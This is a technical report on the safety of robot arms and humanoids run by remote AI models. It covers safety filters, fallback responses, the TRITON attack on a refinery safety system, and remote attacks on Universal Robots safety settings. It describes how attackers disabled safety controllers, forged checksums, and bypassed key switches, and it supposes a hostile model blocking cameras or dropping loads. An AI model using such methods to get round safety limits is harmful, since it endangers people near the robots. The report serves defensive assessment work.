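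Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm, a Franka FR3, with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. They had trained the policy on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none of which included obstacles. On a cluttered table, the arm hit several objects without the filter but finished the task without touching any when the filter was on. In another trial with the filter, it completed the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. The filter ran 150 times a second, which is fast enough for real use. The team reported no collision rate for the real arm, so the 91.2% applies only to the simulator.

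### Errors in the filter's picture of the scene

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the filter has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. They blame the remaining collisions mainly on cases where those assumptions failed because the system picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it, or discarded some of its depth points and underestimated its size. Parts of the arm that the filter did not cover also hit things.

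*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) measures how much protection its filter loses at each stage of perception. The filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and follows a moving hazard with a fixed camera. In simulation, over six patterns of hazard motion, it cut the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. In real-world tests, a small arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

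For a hazard that slid 30 cm and stopped, the collision rate was 46.0% without a filter and 22.4% with the full camera-based system. Giving the filter the hazard's true motion reduced the rate to 20.2%, and adding its exact shape reduced it to 18.4%. Perception errors therefore account for only about 4 points of the 22.4% rate. The rest must come from the filter itself, which does not cover the elbow or upper arm and only approximates how the forearm will move. When the filter finds no permitted command, it executes the policy's original one, whereas a Simplex design would brake, so integrators should check how a filter handles this case.

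The filter's benefit falls quickly when its record of the hazard's position is out of date. If the hazard moved 2.5 cm after the filter had located it, the filter kept 82% of its benefit, but at 5 cm it kept only 28%. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name for the hazard, and the filter guarded a different object. The average collision rate did not change, so an assessor who looked only at the average would miss a fault that can recur whenever the misnamed object is on the table.

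Command filters can fail when they have poor information about the robot or its surroundings. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, tested a four-legged Unitree Go2 that misjudged its own position. The robot collided with obstacles when using a standard barrier filter but avoided them with a version that allowed for the error. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares learned filters that receive obstacle positions with filters that must infer them from images. The image-based filters still had high collision rates on the grabbing and wiping tasks.

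The filter also has to let the robot touch some things. On the real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues' system uses a learned detector to find the banana and the bowl, then clears the boxes around them from the map. It might also clear a person's hand reaching into one of those boxes. These systems use ordinary cameras and learned detectors with no stated rate of dangerous failures, so an assessor cannot treat their output like a certified scanner's.

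### A filter that reads the model's attention

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get the target from the policy itself. The policy, π0.5, has attention heads, which set how strongly it weighs each part of its input. One of these heads concentrates on the object the policy is about to handle. At each step, the filter reads that head, exempts the object with the most attention, and treats every other object it is tracking as an obstacle. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the filter can keep up with a changing scene.

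Park and colleagues compared this attention-guided filter with one that receives the obstacle's true position once, at the start. When obstacles moved, the attention-guided filter collided in 27% of episodes on average, compared with 71% for the other filter and 76% for no filter. With stationary obstacles, it collided more often than the other filter, at 27% against 21%. The gap was wider on long tasks with the obstacle in the arm's path, at 39.5% against 14%, though the team calls the stationary results comparable.

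The team treats the policy as a black box in that they neither retrain nor modify it, but their filter still depends on the policy's internal signals. The model's attention decides which object loses its protection, so the filter fails Wan and colleagues' condition that the model must not influence the set of permitted commands. If a faulty model reaches for a glass jar instead of a box, its attention will probably be on the jar, and the filter will then let the arm hit the jar.

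The signal is also weakest when the policy is doing badly. In 80 long episodes, 36 of which failed, Park and colleagues measured how strongly the head focused on the correct object early on. A successful episode scored higher than a failed one 89% of the time. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats everything as an obstacle. This helps when the model's attention is scattered, but not when it is strongly focused on the wrong object.

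If the model runs in a data center, the attention signal comes from there too, and an intruder who controls the server can falsify it. An integrator could keep some of the benefit by using attention to add obstacles but never to remove them, and by taking the target from the warehouse's own order system. A drop in attention could also warn staff that the task is likely to fail.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a filter that is even less independent, because it corrects the movements while the model is still generating them. With exact obstacle positions from the simulator, it avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. But on the example arm, this filter would run in the data center with the model, where a fault or an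 intruder could disable it, so it cannot be part of the onboard safety layer, though it can make the model's movements safer.

### Why corrected policies fail

These policies learn from demonstrations, and a filter's correction can move the arm somewhere no demonstration went, which makes the policy's next commands unreliable. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS push the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, after which the policy behaved erratically and did not recover. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of episodes that avoided a collision but failed the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with one. Agarwal also notes that the policy cannot respond to a correction until it produces its next chunk of actions. A remote model that sends more than a second of motion at a time would have the same problem.

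Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid the problem by changing only the arm's speed. They worked mainly with diffusion policies, which produce movements by gradually refining random noise. Their filter converts each chunk into a smooth path and, like the reachability shield of Thumm and colleagues, checks that the arm can always brake along that path in time. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs change little when the filter slows the arm.

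On a real Franka FR3, the policies sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They completed 80% of runs with the filter and 79% without it. The arm spent 56% of the time in states where it could have made contact with too much energy when it ran without the filter, and none when it ran with it. In the sorting task, a barrier filter that pushed the arm off its path completed 43% of runs, compared with 80% for braking.

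In simulation, the braking system completed about 70% of tasks with its braking on or off, while the barrier filter completed 4%. An ordinary controller with no protection completed 91%. Braking therefore had almost no effect on task completion, but the conversion to joint movements that the method needs seems to have reduced it by about 20 percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that errors in measuring people's positions stay within known bounds.

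Braking cannot take the arm around an obstacle that stays in its way, so if someone leaves a bottle on the path, the arm stops and waits. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run. A Franka Panda arm, controlled by either π0.5 or Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. The filter followed the AEGIS design. The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded in each case.

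| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Demonstrations along varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Demonstrations around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

In the first row, the arm collided in every run, even when it finished the task. In the other rows it never collided. The filter alone made π0.5 safe but nearly useless, which might tempt an operator to switch the filter off. Training on the same number of demonstrations with more varied paths restored most of the lost usefulness, even when none of the varied demonstrations included an obstacle.

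The policies still needed the filter after better training. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the two policies with varied training avoided collisions in only 80% and 65% of sponge runs, and in 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) proposes training the policy with the same filter it will use in operation, so that it learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

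The perfect safety scores in the table's filtered rows come from 240 runs without a collision, which is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2% per run.

### Comparing 91.2% with a performance level

With VLPSA, the best of these filters on SafeLIBERO, the arm collided in 8.8% of episodes. Hu and colleagues limit episodes to 15 seconds for most tasks and 27.5 seconds for the long ones. An arm that ran such episodes back to back, at about 20 seconds each, would collide about 16 times an hour. A safety function at PL d may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, so the arm would collide at least 16 million times as often as that. The fleet of 10,000 arms would have about 160,000 collisions an hour.

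The 91.2% and the performance level measure different things. The first is the share of attempts without a collision in scenes where the researchers always put an obstacle near the target or in the way. It covers everything from perception to motion, and a collision may be as minor as nudging a milk carton. A performance level measures how often faults leave a protective function unable to act, whether or not anything is in the way. It assumes that the function suits the hazard. The example arm's speed limit could work perfectly for decades while the arm knocked over cartons at 1.0 m/s, because the limit isn't designed to avoid objects.

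A fairer comparison accounts for how often an obstacle appears. If an obstacle blocked the arm's path only once in 1,000 hours, a miss rate of 8.8% would still cause 88 collisions per million hours. A PL d function would have at most one dangerous failure per million hours, and that failure would cause a collision only if an obstacle appeared before a technician repaired it.

Wilkinson and colleagues trace some of the filter's misses to obstacles that the sensors never observe and to objects that slip in the gripper, so a scene that causes a miss on one arm will probably cause one on all 10,000. The published rates also come from policies that researchers trained to do the task. A hostile model could turn the arm to block a camera or loosen its grip on a box, so its collision rate could be much higher.

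## Choosing a safe response for robots that cannot simply stop

Nearly all the protections described so far end by stopping the robot, often by cutting its power. This suits an arm bolted to the floor. Most industrial arms have brakes that springs close when the power fails, so the example arm would stay where it stopped even if none of its software were working, but a standing humanoid would fall over if it lost power.

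That fall could do much more harm than the arm. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by an IEEE study group, gives the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and its mass as 66 kg. If its center of mass drops 75 cm, the fall releases about 490 joules, nearly 40 times the example arm's maximum kinetic energy. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at almost 7 m/s.

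A dropped load is dangerous too, since a 5 kg box that falls 1 m lands with 49 joules, four times the arm's maximum. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, for example to help an elderly person out of bed, which existing rules for collaborative robots do not cover. Letting go could drop the person, and freezing could leave them trapped in the robot's grip. Such a robot has to move to a safe position, and some of its systems must keep working until it gets there.

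### Five responses, from least to most demanding

**Controlled stop.** The example arm needs working drives for 0.3 to 0.4 s, and its brakes take over if they fail. A walking humanoid may need to take another step. In a simple model that treats the robot as a mass on top of a leg, it comes to rest only if it places a foot at the capture point, which lies ahead of its center of mass by

v√(h/g)

where v is its speed, h is the height of its center of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at 0.85 m, the capture point is 29 cm ahead at 1.0 m/s and 15 cm ahead at 0.5 m/s. A foot that extends 12 cm in front of the body is too short in both cases. The stop therefore depends on balance control, posture sensors and a clear patch of floor.

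**Hold position.** An arm can hold still on its brakes, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing. In the same model, an uncorrected lean of 1 degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 s. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, call for at least 200 updates of the robot's own state per second and a whole-body control cycle of at most 20 milliseconds, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A remote model that can take 3.65 s to reply is too slow to keep the robot balanced. Holding also drains the battery, and it is the wrong response if the robot has trapped someone's hand.

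**Setting the load down** also requires the gripper, control of the arm's path and a surface known to be clear. On a humanoid, balance control must cope with the shifting weight. The surface should be a stored location or one that onboard sensors have confirmed is clear, because a bad model could choose a place where someone is standing.

**Kneeling or sitting** brings a humanoid close to a robot arm's resting state, because a seated robot can lose power without falling far. But the robot must keep its balance through a large movement, which takes time. If sitting takes 2 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time.

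**Retreating** requires everything the robot needs to walk, plus sensors that can find people and obstacles in the direction of travel. The example arm can retreat more easily by reversing the path it has just followed, although someone may have stepped into that space.

Prather and Keller give an example of how a humanoid might keep a safe distance from people, but they don't propose it as a rule. When someone approaches, the robot stands almost motionless with both feet down, posed so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The protected zone has a radius equal to the robot's height and stretches in the direction of motion.

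Suppose the robot is walking at 0.5 m/s, the suggested maximum near people in the Chinese standards, and needs 0.1 s to detect someone and 1 s to stop walking and stand still. In that time the person covers 1.76 m and the robot 0.3 m. Adding 1.63 m for a fall toward the person and the earlier 0.3 m for reach and measurement error gives a separation distance of about 4 m, compared with 1.4 m for the example arm.

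### When the fallback is a learned controller

The Simplex architecture relies on a fallback simple enough for engineers to verify, such as braking. On a humanoid, even braking depends on a balance controller, which is often a neural network. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the controller on Digit, the company's warehouse humanoid. The network has fewer than a million parameters, and Agility trained it entirely in simulation. It receives target positions for the hands and torso and computes the steps needed to reach them.

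Agility calls this network an "always on" safety layer. It can keep the robot upright when the remote model fails, but being independent of that model does not make it verified. Agility's evidence consists of simulated training and demonstrations. Agility explains in The Robot Report that such training finds controllers that explore the robot's physical limits, "even if we don't know exactly what those boundaries are ourselves". A Simplex monitor needs those boundaries to decide when to switch to the fallback.

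Performance levels don't help much with balance. Prather and Keller treat balancing as part of the safety system, but they point out that a robot can fall with no broken part, for instance after a hard push. A failure rate per hour works well for faulty components but is a poor measure of such falls, so they recommend measuring how often the robot keeps its balance in stated conditions. The car industry already analyzes hazards that arise without a fault under a separate standard, ISO 21448.

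Suppose 10,000 humanoids work around the clock and each sits down ten times a day as a safety response. If one attempt in 1,000 ends in a fall, the fleet has 100 falls a day. Staying within the PL d limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would allow at most one fall in about 400,000 attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 1.2 million attempts without a fall, and the result would apply only to the floors, loads and pushes in the test.

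Engineers can depend less on the network by writing a conventional controller for sitting down from a few standard postures, which is easier to test than every movement the robot can make. They can also have the robot sit down early. Some motion planners described by Prather and Keller keep the robot in states where one well-placed step would restore its balance, so a monitor could make it sit before it leaves those states. Padding, airbags, a low center of gravity or an overhead support can make a fall less harmful, and a wide wheeled base may remove the problem.

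The remote model can also make the robot lose its balance without altering the balance controller. Agility has used a version of Google's Gemini to give the network its targets. A faulty model might set a target that requires a long reach with a heavy box, a combination the network's training never covered. The onboard safety layer should therefore limit reach, speed and payload to the range in which engineers have tested the robot's balance.

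### What Agility has changed on Digit

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company connected an early Digit humanoid to a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell when communication failed. Cutting power when the signal is lost is good practice for a robot arm, but it created a hazard with Digit.

Agility then put a safety controller on the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also acts when communication is lost. The motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. The safety controller provides functions at PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). An assessor should not apply that grade to the whole stop, because the stop works only if the balance controller keeps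 Digit upright. The Digits Agility deployed before its latest model worked behind physical barriers.

The latest model, Digit 5, is meant to work without them. Agility unveiled it in September 2026 and plans to ship it in 2027. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot moves out of the way, stops or sits down, depending on what kind of human presence it detects. An onboard Nvidia computer handles the detection. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) adds that a partner company, FORT Robotics, will supply a handheld stop control and sensing from outside the robot. A promotional video shows Digit dropping to its knees as someone comes around a corner, but one success gives little idea of how often kneeling fails.

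### ISO 25785-1 and the gap in the standards

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun consultation on the text. The draft covers robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into a workplace.

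The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a humanoid in a care home would not be covered. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, but its examples are forms of human control, so a robot steered by a remote AI model appears to be covered.

Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a component maker in the working group. On that schedule, it would be published around mid-2028, after the first Digit 5 robots ship. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical method.

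Prather and Keller found in 2025 that no standard test existed to validate a robot's balance as a safety function. The first international standard for legged robots has since appeared, but it tests how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles (Jin 2026, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*). To assess safety, an assessor still needs a test like the fall test Prather and Keller propose, in which testers deliberately unbalance the robot and record the impact forces and whether it ends in a safe posture.

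### Lost connections and withdrawn permission

The robot may still be working normally when a remote model stops replying. The onboard safety layer needs a timer to detect missing replies, since some robot interfaces keep the last value they received. The timer must also stop any learned component on the robot that can continue from old instructions.

A very short time limit on the model's replies would cause needless stops, because ordinary replies can take several seconds. Making a humanoid kneel after every delay would be especially unwise, since each kneel carries some risk of a fall. It would be safer for the robot to stand still first and sit only if there is still no reply. A cloud outage would trigger the same response across the whole fleet, a problem covered in a later section.

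An operator may also withdraw a model's permission to control the robot because someone has altered the model or because the job has changed. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that a safe action can still be unauthorized, and that stopping midway can create new risks. Factories should therefore approve exit states in advance. If the example arm is holding a box over an aisle when permission ends, it could discard the model's remaining movements and lower the box onto a bench using a stored motion.

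An engineer can assign a response to each trigger as follows:

1. Check whether the robot and its load would stay put without power. If so, use a controlled stop and then cut the power, unless that would leave someone trapped.
2. If not, list what the trigger leaves working, including power, balance control, the gripper and the detection of people.
3. Choose the least demanding response that uses only those parts and can last until someone arrives.
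4. Check that the robot has time to finish, and that the response won't move it toward a person, drop a load on them or trap them.
5. Choose a second response in case the first fails. The last resort for a balancing robot is a fall, so distance or barriers must keep people out of its way.
6. Store the responses on the robot, where the remote model cannot change or cancel them, and require a person to restart work.

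The table shows one possible set of answers for robots carrying a box. It assumes that the arm's gripper stays closed without power.

| Trigger | Example arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model stops replying | Stop and hold the box | Stand still, then set the box down and sit if the silence continues |
| Operator withdraws permission | Lower the box with a stored motion, then cut power | Set the box down with a stored motion, sit, then cut power |
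| Person comes too close | Controlled stop | Sit if there is time, otherwise stand still with both feet down |
| Arm exceeds its speed limit | Cut power | Cut power to the arms only, then sit |
| Detection of people fails | Controlled stop | Sit on the spot without retreating |
| Power is running out or lost | Brakes close | Sit while enough charge remains |
| Balance control fails | Does not apply | No controlled response remains, so people need distance or barriers |

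Some entries need testing on the actual robot. For example, cutting power to a humanoid's arms could disrupt a balance controller that swings them to keep the robot upright. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points in a task and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved exit. The records should include how quickly the withdrawal reached the motors, who approved the exit and what authority the robot had throughout.

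## What the TRITON attack showed about safety controllers

The safe responses in the previous section all depend on a safety controller that still enforces the limits its engineers set. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi refinery tried to remove that protection by attacking the safety instrumented system (SIS), the separate controller that shuts down an industrial plant when conditions become dangerous. Their malware, known as TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan, was the first publicly reported to target an SIS, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022).

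### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

The safety system at Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea, used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. Some of them protected the burners and the sulfur recovery unit, where a malfunction could cause an explosion or release hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, explains that each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output.

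The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017, and some investigators think they had been there for years. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) attributes their entry to a poorly configured firewall. They then crossed the buffer zone that should have separated the office network from the plant's control network. There they used stolen passwords and a historian, a server that records plant data, to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers.

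On June 2, the intruders' first attempt to load code onto a controller shut down part of the refinery. Engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted a week later. The intruders went undetected for another two months. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later response, blamed Schneider for an inadequate investigation. Schneider replied that the plant had removed the processors and sent them to its laboratory, and that cutting their power had already erased the memory. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives both accounts.

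The attackers returned with an improved version of the malware, which copied itself from one controller to others within hours, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. At 7:43 p.m. on Friday, August 4, six controllers went into a safety shutdown because the program code in their redundant processors had failed a validation check. Control room staff saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The refinery was shut down for 10 days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, but the attack did no physical damage.

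This time, responders found an unauthorized remote session on the engineering workstation, and then the malware. They copied the machine's contents before the intruders deleted their files.

The intruders probably didn't want a shutdown. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) alleges that they designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. According to *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, someone had very likely also developed a second tool to disrupt the plant's ordinary controls, though investigators had not found one.

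In October 2018, the security company FireEye linked the attack to a state research institute in Moscow. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute two years later, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reported. In an indictment unsealed in March 2022, the Justice Department named Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and accused his group of also trying, without success, to break into a US company that ran similar refineries. No court has yet tested these allegations.

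### A reachable network and a key in the wrong position

According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, the malware needed access to the safety network and needed the controller's physical key switch to be in the PROGRAM position, which lets engineers load new logic. In the RUN position, the controller rejects program changes.

Dragos explains that plants connect their control and safety networks to save wiring and support costs and to show safety data on the operators' normal screens. The connection also lets anyone who gets into the control network attack the SIS directly. A firewall that lets data out of the safety network but no commands in would close that route, but engineers would have to walk to the safety workstation for every change. On a mailing list for safety specialists, Mostia (2018), in *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*,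 said the control and safety systems lacked independence because they shared engineering terminals.

Gutmanis said Petro Rabigh's architecture was secure on paper. An assessor of the example arm could make the same mistake of trusting the documented design if they read "separate safety controller" in the manual and checked no further. The certificate covers the controller as it leaves the factory. Whether the installed controller is independent of the remote model depends on which cables the installer plugged in, which computers can open its settings, and who can log in to those computers.

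Staff had left several controllers' keys in the PROGRAM position, and walking from the control room to a controller took about ten minutes. Jack Rhysider, who interviewed the responders for his podcast *Darknet Diaries*, says that operators received an alert about the keys every day and cleared it. ICS-CERT's advisory recommends an alarm for keys left in PROGRAM. The refinery apparently had one, but staff still left the keys there.

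### What the key would and would not have blocked

The malware could not have got onto the controllers if every key switch had been set to RUN. E&E News reports that the intruders overwrote only the devices in program mode.

After that first infection, the key no longer protected the controller. CISA found that the implanted code accepted commands whatever position the key was in, so a technician who noticed the mistake in July and turned every key back to RUN would not have removed the intruders. This suggests that the key does not physically cut anything off. The controller's software checks the key's position and enforces the restrictions, so altered software can ignore it. A robot maker who wants a stronger switch would have to make it break the circuit through which changes arrive.

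The key also doesn't help during legitimate maintenance, when it is supposed to be in PROGRAM. An intruder who controls the engineering workstation can wait until then. Newer Triconex controllers require a digital certificate for program changes, but CISA warns that the certificates are stored on the programming workstation, so an intruder there might be able to use them.

The TRITON malware existed only in the safety controller's memory, so removing power for a full restart erased it, according to Dragos' *TRISIS Takeaways*. Safety controllers in a refinery may run for ten years without a full restart. A robot arm could restart every night with almost no disruption, which would clear this kind of malware but not undo a changed setting in permanent storage.

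### Failure without a symptom

A Triconex advertisement, which Rhysider plays in his podcast, claims more than 600 million hours of operation without a failure on demand. Read as a failure rate, that would beat PL e, but like a performance level it covers only random faults. The firmware had two security flaws, and every controller of that model had them if it ran one of the affected versions. (Dragos had said in its first report that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in the product. Schneider and the US government found the flaws during the later investigation.)

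A disabled protective system looks the same as a working one until the plant needs it. Dragos says that nobody can be certain a Triconex controller is clean without taking it apart, because malware could falsify anything the controller reports.

This limits what the example arm's safety checksum can prove. If an intruder has altered the software that calculates and displays the checksum, the arm can keep showing the old checksum. A better check is to clear the area, command the arm to exceed its limit, and measure with a separate instrument whether it stops. Even this test would miss code that waits for a later signal before disabling the limit.

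The Petro Rabigh plant discovered the attack because the malware had a fault. The validation check seems to have detected it by accident, since engineers build redundancy into safety controllers to catch a failing processor. If the intruders had altered every processor's copy of the code in the same way, the check would probably have passed.

There were other warnings besides the shutdowns. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 observable signs of the intrusion before August 4, and rates 14 of them as fairly easy to notice. The company's antivirus software had flagged a password-stealing tool. But people investigated because of the shutdowns, and after the first one they looked for a broken part.

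For a large robot fleet, it makes more sense to look for patterns in unexplained safety stops than to treat every one as possible tampering and save the controller's memory before anyone cuts the power. If each of the 10,000 arms has one unexplained stop a year, technicians face about 27 a day, and loose connectors and dirty sensors will cause nearly all of them. Patterns to look for include several controllers stopping together and a stop soon after an unscheduled settings change, both of which occurred in the August shutdown.

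### Why the attack was hard to repeat, and why robots differ

Dragos judged in 2017 that the attack would not scale easily. Engineers design each SIS after a hazard analysis of one plant. An attacker who wants to cause an explosion has to know which protection to remove, at which point in the process, and which mechanical safeguards would still prevent the damage. That knowledge is difficult to steal over a network and of little use at another plant. CISA similarly says it cannot assess the malware's impact on any individual facility because each one is unique.

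Dragos later found that TRITON infected two different firmware releases without modification. So the method of taking control carried over from one installation to another, at least within the same controller model, but the knowledge of what to do with the controllers did not.

Both halves of an attack can be reused on robots of the same model. The example arms share hardware and firmware, and an operator may well have copied one settings file to all 10,000. Raising the speed limit from 1.0 to 3 m/s multiplies an arm's possible kinetic energy by nine in any warehouse, and the attacker needn't know what the warehouse stores. Safety planes differ between sites, but an attacker can delete them without knowing the site.

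The refinery attackers would also have needed a way to push the process into a dangerous state once the SIS was out of action. Someone who controls the remote model already has that, along with camera images from every site. The worst case for an assessor is therefore one intrusion that reaches both the model and the limits. It becomes much more likely if the same staff accounts or the same servers distribute model updates and safety settings. (The next section covers the ways in that researchers have found on real robots.)

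A physical key on each arm would restore much of the obstacle that Dragos described, because nobody can turn the keys over the internet. But at ten minutes per arm, changing the settings on all 10,000 arms would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten months of one technician's working time. An operator who changes settings often would be tempted to leave the keys turned, as the refinery's staff were. A key therefore suits limits that rarely change, such as the arm's maximum speed, better than zones that move with the shelving.

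### What makes robots less dangerous than a refinery

Robot arms involve much less energy than a petrochemical plant. E&E News compares the possible outcome at Petro Rabigh to the 2005 explosion at a refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. If all 10,000 example arms moved at 3 m/s at once, their combined kinetic energy would be about 1.1 megajoules, the energy released by burning 25 grams of gasoline. A single arm cannot hurt a whole town, but total energy is a poor guide to how many people get hurt, because each arm may have someone standing next to it.

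Robot safety functions are also simpler than those in a refinery. A speed limit compares one measured quantity with one number, and staff can test it on the real arm in minutes, whereas a refinery cannot stage a hydrogen sulfide leak to test its shutdown system. A simple limit is easier to back up with hardware that software cannot change. Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure relief valves and relay-based logic for plants. For an arm, the equivalents are steel stops on the joints, or motors and gears that cannot reach 3 m/s. If the hardware can reach only 1.5 m/s, an attacker who deletes a 1 m/s speed limit can raise the arm's kinetic energy to 2.25 times its value at the limit, instead of nine times.

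People near a robot can see it misbehave and can usually reach an emergency stop, while the refinery's operators had no sign that their safety system had changed. But an arm moving at 3 m/s covers a meter in a third of a second, before most people could press the button, so the button is more likely to prevent a second blow than the first. On arms like those from Universal Robots, the button is also an input to the safety controller, so an intruder who has altered the controller may have disabled the button too. A separate switch that cuts the arm's main power supply avoids this problem, as long as the arm's brakes hold it when the power goes.

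## Protecting a robot's safety settings from remote change

The refinery intruders had to write code for the safety controller they attacked, but an attacker may only need to change a stored number to make a robot arm move dangerously.

### Where the settings are and what guards them

On a Universal Robots arm, the safety controller is a separate circuit board with two processors. A network cable links it to the main board, according to Universal Robots' *C201 Setup of Safety Control Board failed*. The main board is a Linux computer that runs PolyScope, the software behind the settings screens. According to a post in *Safety Checksum*, a thread on the company's user forum, this computer keeps the safety settings in two files, one for the settings in force and one for those saved with a particular installation. The safety board can stop the arm on its own, but it appears to load its limits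 from the main computer at start-up. Invalid values cause a fault.

The integrator is responsible for the settings. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) quotes the company's rule that anyone who changes a safety parameter must treat the whole robot system as new and update its safety approval, including the risk assessment. Remote changes are made without these steps.

Passwords are the first safeguard. Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* explains that PolyScope X, the newer version of the software, has separate passwords for administration, operating mode and safety settings. Permission to change the network settings therefore doesn't also let a technician raise the speed limit. But Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration* prints the default safety password, so it offers little protection until the integrator changes it. The password also protects only the settings screen,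 so an intruder who controls the underlying computer can access the files directly.

As a second safeguard, PolyScope continuously checks that the displayed settings match the running ones, and the arm reports a fault if they differ. This catches a damaged file or an incomplete update. The safety checksum lets a person make a similar comparison by eye. If each of its four characters can be any letter or digit, there are about 1.7 million possible codes, so an accidental change will almost never leave the code the same. A forger could deliberately keep the code the same, because a checksum formula contains no secret.

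Finally, new settings take effect only after a restart, which gives people on site a chance to notice the change. This helps less in a fleet that restarts every night, because the restart that clears malware from a controller's memory would also load any settings file an intruder had changed during the day.

### Two demonstrations

In 2017, the security company IOActive showed that an intruder on the same network as a Universal Robots arm could raise the arm's limits and disable its safety planes and emergency stop inputs. Some of the arm's network services did not check who was sending commands. No ordinary request to the service IOActive attacked could change a safety setting, but a programming error in that service let an intruder take control of the arm's main computer.

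The intruder never needed the safety password. The altered settings also had the same checksum as the originals, so an integrator who had written the correct checksum on the control box would have seen a match. IOActive ran the demonstration on the maker's simulator, using the real controller program, so it doesn't prove that a physical safety board would have accepted the altered file.

*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes an attack on a mobile transport robot with a separate safety controller. When safety-rated scanners detected a nearby obstacle, the controller cut power to the motors. But the controller was on the robot's internal network, and anyone nearby could join that network through the robot's own Wi-Fi, which had a default password. An intruder could replace the safety program so that the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them, and could disable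 the emergency stop in the same way. An inspector who checked only that the scanners responded would have missed the problem, which the maker has since fixed.

### The 2026 flaws in Universal Robots arms

In May 2026, Universal Robots disclosed a flaw (*CVE-2026-8153*) in the Dashboard Server, which lets outside programs start and stop the robot's work. Anyone who could reach the service could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and version 5.25.1 of PolyScope 5 fixes it. An arm is exposed only if someone has enabled the service and the attacker can reach its network port, which company firewalls normally block from the internet.

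Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, is less reassured by firewalls. She told SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that the networks around these arms are often flat, meaning any machine on them can reach any other. An intruder who gets into one machine could then take over a whole fleet. NVD's *CVE-2020-10265*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, had recorded the missing login six years earlier.

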